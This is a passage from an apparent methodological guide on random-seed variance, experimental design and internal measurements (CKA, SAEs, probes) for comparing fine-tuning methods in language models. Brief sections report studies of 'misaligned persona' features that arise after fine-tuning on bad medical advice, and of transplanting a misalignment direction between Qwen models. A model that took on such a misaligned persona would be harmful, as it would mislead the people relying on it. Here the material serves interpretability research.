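Copying the outputs made the models more alike. In the first poor model, the divergence from the teacher's probabilities fell from 0.060 to 0.026, but the ability to generalize did not transfer. Extra training doesn't explain the benefit of copying the representation, since the same number of additional steps without copying gave a score of only 0.10. Restraining the model's activations during fine-tuning doesn't explain it either, because pulling them toward the model's own earlier state left the scores below the threshold.

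These comparisons are evidence of causation because each starts from the same poor model and changes one part of its training. Yang and Park also copied the representations of each of 274 teacher models into the same poor student model, and the student's score depended on the teacher. With a version of fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation, the correlation between the student's score and the teacher's was 0.70. The choice of teacher would not have mattered if pulling the activations toward any target had worked equally well.

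Copying raised the scores only to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 that the true coordinates gave. When Yang and Park switched off the copying loss before fine-tuning, the first model reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, while the second reached only 0.10. The experiments also don't identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple summaries of its geometry, such as how many dimensions it effectively uses, barely correlated with the OOD score (0.16 at most), so a researcher who compared the models by these summaries would have missed the difference behind their OOD scores.

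The distance a model's weights moved during fine-tuning was more informative. Models that generalized better changed their weights less (r = −0.40), probably because they could learn the task with the representations they already had. Models that generalized poorly fitted the training examples by reshaping their representations. A large change from the base model can therefore be a sign that the base model was badly suited to the task.

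### The same test in Pythia

Pythia is a family of public language models whose developers pretrained some sizes ten times, each time with a different seed. Yang and Park used the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They taught the models invented facts about which city each of 400 people lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they live in. In the OOD test, the models had to answer this question about the other 160 people by combining two facts they had learned separately.

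With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones. Yang and Park then copied a strong model's representation into the worst of the smaller models, which had averaged 0.222 over four fine-tuning seeds. Pulling its tenth-layer activations toward the strong model's raised accuracy to 0.403, while a control that pulled them toward the model's own earlier state raised it to 0.256. The difference, 0.147, is a fair estimate of what the strong model's representation contributed. Every run that received the representation beat every control run. Copying at the second of the twelve layers didn't produce this benefit.

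The result also held in the larger models, but only with well-chosen settings. Yang and Park first tried strong copying at middle layers, which did no better than the control. They then tried weaker copying at deeper layers. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, copying beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient and settings, with no overlap between the runs. One of the two teachers had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, lower than one of the models it improved. Yang and Park had chosen it for its score when fine-tuning limited changes to the representation. A model with a good representation can evidently still score poorly, because ordinary fine-tuning can damage that representation.

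The main experiments used tiny models in an artificial world, and even the larger Pythia models are very small by current standards. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the lottery occurs in pretraining at larger scale.

### What stays the same across seeds

Runs can behave almost identically even when their weights are far apart. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 seeds of a model that predicts brain activity, fine-tuned with LoRA. The weight changes from two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The adapters had a real effect, since the change in the predictions was 42% as large as the predictions themselves.

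The updates are perpendicular because of how LoRA works. The thin matrix with random starting values changes little during training, so it largely fixes the directions in which the weights can move. Two random sets of directions in a very large space are almost always close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular updates of equal length are √2, or about 1.41, times that length apart, and the measured ratio was 1.396. By this measure the reruns were further from each other than from the base model, although they had learned nearly the same thing. In the BERT runs, where training changed all the weights from a common start, grouping the runs by ordinary distance between weights gave much the same groups as the barriers did.

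Features can also be stable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find "misaligned persona" features, which become more active in models with emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It measured the average change in activations just before the model begins its answer, then ranked an SAE's 131,072 features by how closely their directions matched that change.

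Those results came from one fine-tuning run per model. A quick follow-up fine-tuned both models with three seeds each and compared the 200 top-ranked features from each run. All three lists shared 158 features in Qwen and 145 in Llama. Three random lists of 200 would almost never share even one feature. Some of the missing features probably only fell below the cut-off, because 93% to 100% of one run's top 100 features were in another run's top 200.

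The individual features that the original study singled out were less consistent in Qwen. Of ten that seemed relevant to misalignment, nine appeared on at least two lists but only five on all three. In Llama, all ten appeared on every list.

This is good evidence that the average change has a similar direction in every run, though it comes from a preliminary check with only three seeds per model. The ranking ignores the size of the change, so a run that moved twice as far in the same direction would produce the same list. All the runs used the same SAE, trained on the original model, which removes the differences that retraining the SAE would add. A stable feature isn't necessarily specific to the harmful data, since in Llama the ten features also became surprisingly active after training on good advice.

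### The same structure in different places

Models pretrained with different seeds can share an overall organization but use different parts for the same job. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four pretraining runs of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. The model's working parts are its 16 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. For many words in context, the researchers estimated how strongly the prediction depended on each head, then mapped the words so that those with similar patterns of dependence were close together.

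The four maps looked very similar. Word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences appeared in corresponding regions, and all four maps had a separate region for long strings of spaces. That region broke away from the rest of the map during training in only two of the four runs.

The heads that did particular jobs differed between runs, as the next table shows. Each head's label gives its layer and then its position in that layer. An induction head helps continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, using information from heads that look at the previous word.

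| Seed | Heads for the previous word | Head for the current word | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Comparing head 1:6 across runs would show a large difference between the first two seeds, even though both models have induction heads. Part of that difference comes from how the heads are numbered, since reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change what the model computes. But renumbering can't explain why seeds 1 and 4 use two induction heads while seeds 2 and 3 use one. The similarity of the maps is judged partly by eye, and the mapping technique can distort distances. Wang and colleagues also examined the other three seeds less closely than the first.

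In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Before measuring the distance between two models, they trained a reversible network to translate one model's activations into the other's. The remaining distance was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the deeper ones. After fine-tuning, the early layers were still similar, but the largest distance in the deeper layers had doubled to about 0.12. Runs also diverged in later layers in the stitching experiments. Because such a flexible translation can remove real differences between models, these distances probably understate how much the models differ.

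The outputs of different runs also converge unevenly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between about 16 and 256 training steps, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is. From 256 to about 2,000 steps, they moved apart as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at prediction. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started.

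The runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended training further apart than they started. The measured spread between runs therefore depends on the text researchers use. Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results don't show whether the models' internals also converged.

### Runs that share a base model

When runs share a base model, researchers can usually compare them part by part, because the runs start with the same heads in the same positions and fine-tuning seems to leave them there. For separately pretrained runs, researchers first need to match up the parts. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models typically have a low-loss straight line between them only if they share the early part of their training or if an algorithm has matched up their neurons. Sharing a base doesn't guarantee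 such a line, as the barriers between the BERT runs show.

Some directions keep their effect when moved between different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect is small, but it suggests the direction has a similar meaning in both models.

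Most comparisons of alignment methods start every run from the same base model, so their reruns don't include variation from pretraining. In Yang and Park's random sample, reruns of fine-tuning alone had a standard deviation of 0.021. Repeating the pretraining as well would have given about 0.042, the square root of 0.036² (pretraining) + 0.021² (fine-tuning). The smaller figure is the right one for a claim about two methods applied to that base model, but it would make a claim about the methods in general look twice as precise as it is.

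## Choosing what the reruns vary and what they hold fixed

A rerun can repeat all of training, including pretraining, or only the last stage with the examples in a new order. Both change the seed, but they produce different spreads of results and support different claims, so researchers need to decide what their reruns will vary before they train anything.

### The sources of randomness

The table lists the sources in the order they enter training. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's activations at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

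| Source | Varying it supports a claim about | Fixing it leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | models pretrained in this way | the result holds for another base model |
| SFT starting point | training that follows this kind of SFT | the result depends on one SFT run |
| Reward model | reward models trained in this way | the result reflects one reward model's errors |
| Adapter initialization | LoRA from any random start | the result depends on the directions that one start favoured |
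| Data order | this dataset in any order | one order was lucky |
| Dropout | training at this dropout rate | one pattern of dropped activations mattered |
| Sampled answers | reinforcement learning on whatever the model happens to write | a few early answers steered the run |
| Hardware | training on this kind of machine | the same run would come out the same again |

Holding a source of variation fixed is reasonable if the claim is limited to that setting. For example, a developer with only one base model doesn't need to know what would happen on another.

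The reward model is an easily overlooked source of variation, because researchers often train one and use it for every reinforcement learning run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar comparisons between summaries, the largest models chose the better one 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed what the language model wrote, and the trained model became closely fitted to the reward model that had scored it. Runs that share a reward model share its errors, so the spread between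 those runs doesn't reflect them. This source of variation is absent when a program checks the answers instead, as in the GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues.

Those GRPO runs also updated all of the model's weights, with no adapter, so they all started from identical values. Their spread comes from differences that arise during training, such as the sampled answers. The LoRA runs in the same study also vary in their initial adapter weights, so the two groups' spreads come from different sets of sources.

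Hardware noise arises because a graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the sum slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one test of a single operation. It also notes that researchers can't seed this noise, only turn it on or off. Small differences grow during training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), GPU runs with everything else fixed had different weights within 100 steps, whereas runs on ordinary processors were identical. Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice with the same seed, machine and batches of data, and the two runs agreed exactly for five steps before diverging. GPU training can also repeat exactly, as it did in Li's study, where faulty seeding produced exact copies.

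### Several runs from each of several bases

In a nested design, researchers take several base models and train several runs from each. The measurement from run j on base i is

y_ij = μ + P_i + F_ij

Here μ is the average over all bases and runs, P_i is the deviation due to the pretraining of base i, and F_ij is the deviation due to the individual fine-tuning run. If these deviations have variances σP² and σF², the average of a design with b bases and r runs per base has variance

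σP²/b + σF²/(b × r)

Adding fine-tuning runs shrinks only the second term. Given Yang and Park's standard deviations of 0.036 for pretraining and 0.021 for fine-tuning, the average of ten runs from one base would have a standard error of 0.037, compared with 0.013 for one run from each of ten bases. Even a thousand runs from one base would leave a standard error of 0.036.

Comparing two methods is easier if both start from the same bases, because P_i then cancels. The remaining problem is that the gap between the methods may itself change from base to base. If that change has variance σG², and the fine-tuning runs of the two methods have variances σA² and σB², the estimated gap has variance

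σG²/b + (σA² + σB²)/(b × r)

Runs from a single base give no information about σG², however many there are, so claims based on them apply only to that base. The gap can change a great deal between bases. SimPO went from worst to first among Li's supervised methods when the base changed, although the bases also differed in size. The same formulas hold for an internal measurement made up of many numbers if each variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

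### MultiBERTs and the multi-bootstrap

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds so that researchers could distinguish the effects of a training procedure from the peculiarities of one model. Their main example concerns gender bias in systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to. They scored how strongly each system associated each of 60 occupations with one gender, then calculated the correlation between those scores and the occupations' gender balance in US employment statistics. A correlation of zero means no bias of this kind.

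To reduce the bias, they trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. They then trained five classifiers with different seeds on top of each treated and untreated model. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the untreated models and from 0.0 to 0.4 across the treated ones. A researcher who compared one untreated model with an unrelated treated one might have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

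Because every treated model had an untreated twin, Sellam and colleagues could compare them in pairs. They calculated the uncertainty with a procedure they call the multi-bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 available in the same way.
3. Calculate the average bias with and without treatment for these seeds and occupations, averaging over all five classifiers for each seed, and take the difference.
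4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 differences estimates the uncertainty, and the share with the wrong sign is the p-value. The treatment reduced the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001. Averaging over the classifiers in step 3 matters because 125 classifiers trained on 25 models are not 125 independent results.

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These had no one-to-one counterparts among the models that had only received extra training, so the multi-bootstrap drew seeds separately for each group but used the same occupations for both. The average correlation was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for those that had only received extra training. The evidence for a difference can look stronger or weaker depending on what the bootstrap redraws.

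| Redrawn | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The p-value of 0.005 applies to a claim about these 60 occupations, and 0.053 to a claim about these particular models. To claim that new models would also be less biased on new occupations, researchers have to use 0.132. Comparisons of internals have the same structure, with the texts on which researchers record activations taking the place of the occupations.

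Another of their experiments shows that two bases can look convincingly different when only their seeds differ. They trained 25 classifiers on each of several pretrained models. The average correlation was 0.368 for the model from seed 0 and 0.571 for the model from seed 1, with a p-value of 0.009. If the two models had come from different pretraining procedures, 25 runs on each would have seemed like strong evidence that the procedures differ in their effects. Seed 1 stood out from the others, so choosing it for the comparison made the p-value too low, but many alignment studies wouldn't have a third base to compare against and so couldn't tell that it was unusual.

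The mathematical justification for the multi-bootstrap assumes many seeds. With four seeds, resampling them underestimates the seed variance of the average by a quarter and can produce only a few distinct samples.

### Every initialization with every data order

Initialization and data order are separate choices, so researchers can combine every initialization with every order. This is a crossed design, and the measurement for initialization i and order j is

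y_ij = μ + I_i + D_j + C_ij

I_i and D_j are the effects of the initialization and the order on their own, and C_ij is the effect of that particular combination.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues used this design to fine-tune BERT on four tasks. They combined 25 initializations with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 with 15 on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in total. The initializations differed only in the final layer, which contains 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

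Dodge and colleagues found that initialization and data order contribute about equally to the spread. On a task of recognising paraphrases, the average standard deviation was 0.061 when both varied and 0.058 or 0.059 when one was fixed, depending on which, so fixing either removed very little of the spread. Squaring these figures suggests that the separate effects of initialization and order together account for only about a sixth of the variance. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation was 0.101 when both varied and 0.090 or 0.095 when one was fixed, which makes that share about a third. The rest comes from particular combinations of initialization and order, and perhaps from hardware noise, which the design can't separate because each combination was run only once. Yang and Park also found signs of an effect from combinations in their pretraining experiment.

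Initialization had some effect of its own. One initialization ranked first by average score on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. A laboratory that used it for every run would see nearly the full spread between data orders but would overestimate the average score across initializations.

These results concern test scores, and the variation could divide very differently among its sources when measured in a model's internals. In LoRA, for example, differences in the initial adapter weights may account for most of the distance between two runs' weights even when they hardly affect accuracy.

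Using the same seeds for two methods can hide a real difference between them. If the first SFT run and the first DPO run start with the same adapter weights, their seed deviations are related, and the runs will probably lie closer together than independent runs would. The distance between two SFT runs with different initial weights is then too large to serve as a baseline for that pair. This can happen by accident when researchers number the seeds 0 to 3 for both methods. They can avoid the problem by comparing only runs with different initial weights, or by building the baseline from SFT runs that share initial weights and differ in data order.

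### A recipe's spread is smaller than a method's

Reruns with new seeds measure the variation of one recipe. A claim about DPO in general also covers other learning rates, datasets and numbers of steps. The variance over all DPO runs is

average variance within a recipe + variance of the recipes' averages

The second term can't be negative, so the seed variance, averaged over recipes, is no larger than the method's variance. A single unusually unstable recipe could still have a seed variance larger than the method's. If runs of a typical recipe have a standard deviation of 1 and the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3, the method's standard deviation is √10, about 3.2. A baseline from seeds alone would be less than a third of that.

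Choices about data can change what a method teaches. Chen and colleagues built their DPO dataset from 900 function-calling tasks, pairing each correct call with a different answer written by the model. In their first version, every rejected answer was a long passage of reasoning instead of a function call. DPO would have taught the model to skip the reasoning, when the aim was to teach it which calls are correct. They noticed the problem before training and rebuilt the dataset, with 398 usable pairs. Both versions met the original requirement that the rejected answer differ from the correct one, and a paper could have described either as DPO on function-calling data.

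Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. They varied one source at a time, with 200 runs for each source within training. Resampling the data caused the most variance in test performance. Initialization generally caused less than half as much, and data order caused about as much as initialization. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, this caused as much variance as initialization, although researchers usually search once and treat the result as fixed.

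The large effect of resampling the data is weaker evidence about a model's internals than it seems, because each new sample changed the test examples as well as the training examples. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the limited size of the test sets explained most of the effect. New training data might change the internals much less or much more than the effect suggests.

They also explain why more seeds eventually stop helping. Runs that share a fixed choice are correlated, because that choice shifts them all in the same direction. If a single run has variance V and two runs have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

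V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of runs is only as informative as two independent ones. This is the nested formula with one base, since ρV is the variance due to whatever stays fixed.

In their experiments, varying only the initialization never did better than two fully independent repetitions, even with 100 runs. For the same number of runs, varying everything except the hyperparameter search did as well as 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search each time. Varying more sources usually widens the spread between runs, but it makes their average a better estimate of how the procedure behaves.

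To support a claim about a method, researchers need to sample recipes as well as seeds. The nested formula still applies, with recipes in place of bases, so five recipes with two runs each are usually more informative than one recipe with ten runs. DPO recipes have no natural probability distribution, so researchers have to define a range, such as the settings in published work or all learning rates that reach a certain validation score, and their conclusion applies to that range.

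### Which settings to match

Recipes for two different methods should at least share the base model, the prompts where possible, and the type of training, such as LoRA of a given rank. It is less clear whether they should also share the learning rate and training length.

Li used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for every method. Chen and colleagues used the same adapter shape and 29 steps for both SFT and DPO, but SFT had ten times the learning rate and 5% dropout, while DPO had no dropout. So they describe their result as a comparison of two standard recipes, which doesn't isolate the effect of the training objectives.

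Methods often need different settings to work well, so matching every setting can make a comparison unfair. A learning rate that suits SFT may barely train a DPO model or may make it unstable, and the comparison would then mainly show which method the shared rate suited. In Li's study, the smallest model scored 0.15% on GSM8K after training with CISPO, a GRPO variant, down from 19.6% before. CISPO's built-in limit on the size of updates took effect 73% to 85% of the time. Li attributes the low score to the way CISPO assigns credit for an answer, but Li tried only one setting for the limit, so an unsuitable setting might also be responsible.

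Matching one quantity can also unbalance another. At 29 steps, Chen and colleagues' SFT runs had seen their 900 examples about once, and their DPO runs had seen their 398 pairs more than twice. Stopping every method at the same displacement from the base model would be worse, because the stopping point would then depend on the measurement under study. Chen and colleagues rejected that option for this reason before training.

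Researchers can best answer the objection by comparing tuned recipes and saying that they are doing so. They can give each method the same tuning budget and choose its settings by a validation score, without looking at the internal measurement. Their claim is then about SFT and DPO as tuned by this procedure, which is usually what a developer wants to know about. If resources allow, they should repeat the tuning with new seeds, since a single search may produce unusual settings.

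A comparison of tuned recipes can't show whether the objective itself caused a difference, because the learning rate may have caused it. To check this, researchers can also train both methods at several shared learning rates. If the difference appears at every rate where both methods train properly, the learning rate probably didn't cause it.

### When the seed doesn't reach everything

Training software often has several random number generators, and setting one seed may not control them all. In their original SFT run, Chen and colleagues set the seed only in the training component, which fixed the data order but not the adapter's initial weights. Depending on the software, this mistake can give every run the same initial weights or give each run different ones that nobody can reproduce. For their reruns, Chen and colleagues set the seed before building the model, so both the initial weights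 and the data order varied. Their first DPO runs used new initial weights but the same data order every time.

Li traced the identical supervised runs to the seeding of DistributedSampler, a component of the PyTorch software library, and warns that other studies probably have the same fault. The 7-billion-parameter runs probably had a second fault. They used LoRA, so their initial adapter weights should have differed between seeds even with the data in the same order. But the scores were the same for every seed, which suggests that changing the seed didn't change those weights either. If so, correcting only the sampler would have left variation from the adapter's initial weights out of the measured spread.

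If changing the seed has no effect because of a fault, the spread will be zero, which can look like good reproducibility. If the seed changes only some of what it should, the fault is harder to notice because the runs still differ. Researchers can check for both faults before the main experiment by saving the initial adapter weights and the first few batches of each run. Runs with different seeds should differ in both the weights and the batches, unless the design fixes one of them. Researchers can also train one seed twice to measure how much of the spread comes from hardware.

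The starting model needs the same check. Chen and colleagues' GRPO script would have started from an SFT model if it had found a certain configuration file. The file was missing, so all the runs started from the base model as intended.

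## Choosing an internal measurement and finding its own noise

Researchers can observe the variation between runs only by using a procedure that turns each model's internals into numbers to compare. Some of these procedures involve training another network with its own seed, so they can give different results for the same model. Others give the same result every time but miss differences that matter.

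| Instrument | What it leaves out | Does it have its own seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weight updates | Whether the changes affect activations or answers | No |
| CKA | Average activation, overall scale, rotations and most small components | No |
| Procrustes distance | Average activation, rotations and usually overall scale | No |
| Probe direction | Everything unrelated to the chosen label | Sometimes, with little effect |
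| SAE features | Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild | Yes |
| Crosscoder features | Whatever the crosscoder fails to rebuild, and often small differences between models | Yes |

All of these except the weight distance also depend on which texts the researchers use.

### Distances between weights and between activations

To compare the weights from two runs, researchers subtract the base model's weights from each run's and measure the distance between the resulting updates. With LoRA, they should compare the products of the thin matrices, because many different pairs of thin matrices have the same product. Weights can differ a great deal with little effect on what the model does, and this harmless variation can hide a real difference between methods. In the brain-encoding runs, for example, the updates were nearly perpendicular but the changes in predictions were nearly identical.

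To compare activations, researchers run the same texts through both models. Let A be one model's activations at some layer, with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, and subtract each row's mean. Let B be the same for the other model. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same way relative to one another, and 1 − CKA serves as a distance.

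The Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left. Its square is

d²(A, B) = min ‖B − RA‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖ABᵀ‖\*

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections R, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually rescale A and B to length 1 first, so d² lies between 0 and 2.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, notes that CKA stays the same when either model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. This invariance is useful for comparing separately pretrained models, whose neurons have no common order. Runs from one base model usually have matching neurons, so researchers can also report the plain distance ‖A − B‖, which counts rotations as differences. CKA and the Procrustes distance both subtract the mean activations, so neither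 detects a shift that is the same for every text, although such a shift can alter behaviour. The misaligned persona features described earlier came from this kind of average change.

CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose 90% of the variance in A lies along one direction and 10% along another, and B is the same but without the second direction. After rescaling, CKA is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994, so the CKA distance is only 0.006 out of a possible 1. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√0.9, or 0.10 out of a possible 2.

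The number of texts also affects CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of texts, the estimated CKA approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, whatever the true similarity. Runs of the same base model have the same number of neurons, so this won't usually favour one method, but it can make every pair of runs look alike. Randomly re-pairing the texts between the two models shows how high CKA would be if the models had nothing in common. Using more texts reduces this bias, though according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), CKA has no unbiased estimator.

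### Testing distances against behaviour

CKA became popular partly because it found similarity between networks trained with different seeds when several other measures didn't, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). But a measure can also give a small distance between seeds because it is insensitive. To examine this, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the distance between two pretraining seeds of BERT as a threshold. They deleted principal components from the last layer's activations, starting with those with the least variance, until the distance from the original exceeded the threshold.

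They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA passed its threshold. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance passed its threshold with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%. They also tested projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for correlated directions in the two sets of activations. It passed its threshold with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%. However, PWCCA had a different problem, because it measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

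Ding and colleagues then tested the measures on larger sets of models. In each set, they calculated every other model's distance from the most accurate model and compared the order of these distances with the order of the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
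|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
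| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The third row uses the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues. The distances partly predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) differences without any OOD text, since the activations came from ordinary sentence pairs. The last three rows also concern OOD accuracy, but no measure predicted it well there. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because accuracy varied less in these sets than on HANS, or because variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to measure.

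A short distance between two runs is therefore weak evidence that they will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. Even the HANS result applies only to distances from the most accurate run, and two inaccurate runs can be far apart because they make different mistakes. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures across the tests, so it is a reasonable default when researchers need to ignore rotations.

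### Probe directions and the chat template

A probe direction separates two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can find one by training a linear classifier or by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on the other. The subtraction involves no randomness. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the seed hardly matters. Without the penalty, if there are more neurons than examples, many directions may separate the examples perfectly, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

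Researchers also have to decide whether to refit the probe for each run. A refitted probe tests whether the activations still carry the information, even if the model doesn't use it. A probe from the base model tests whether the information still lies in the same direction. If training rotates the activations, the refitted probe may be as accurate as before while the base-model probe fails.

Chat models are trained on conversations in a chat template, a format with special markers around each turn. When researchers compare an aligned model with its base model, they often give the aligned model prompts in its template and the base model plain text, so the difference in activations also includes the effect of the formatting.

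In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured this effect in three pairs of base and aligned models. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations from the aligned model's for 200 harmful requests, then computed the effective rank of the differences, which is the number of directions that account for 95% of their total squared size. Nakamura also compared the main direction of change with the refusal direction, the difference between the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

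| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, different formats | about 46 | about 34 | about 34 |
| Effective rank, same template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Cosine with refusal direction, different formats | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Cosine with refusal direction, same template | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Cosine after also subtracting the change on harmless requests | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

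The mismatched formats inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Giving both models the template corrected this but barely changed the main direction, which mostly reflected a shift common to harmful and harmless requests. The direction resembled the refusal direction only after Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless requests. Some of that resemblance is built into the calculation, because the average of the corrected differences is the aligned model's refusal direction minus the same quantity for the base model. That average will therefore be similar to the aligned model's refusal direction unless the base model's quantity is large.

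Removing the chat template from both models would also make the formats match, but it could hide much of what alignment training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that 40% of the features specific to a chat model were active mainly on the template's markers.

Reruns can't reveal this problem, because the formatting shifts every run in nearly the same way. The runs would lie close together and far from the base model even if training had changed almost nothing. The shift can also make two methods' changes from the base model look more alike than they are, since both include it.

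### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so researchers must match them before comparing two SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

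Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using identical data in the same order. They differed only in their initial weights, yet they shared just 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Researchers who train a separate SAE on each of two models could therefore find that most of the features differ even if the models are identical.

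Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a feature will appear in another SAE. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. The proportion of shared features was smaller in larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

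Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE, using the same cosine threshold but only the output weights. The average probability was about 75%. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model and matching rule were different and the dictionaries were smaller.

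The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Seed noise is therefore a greater problem when listing individual features than when measuring overall reconstruction.

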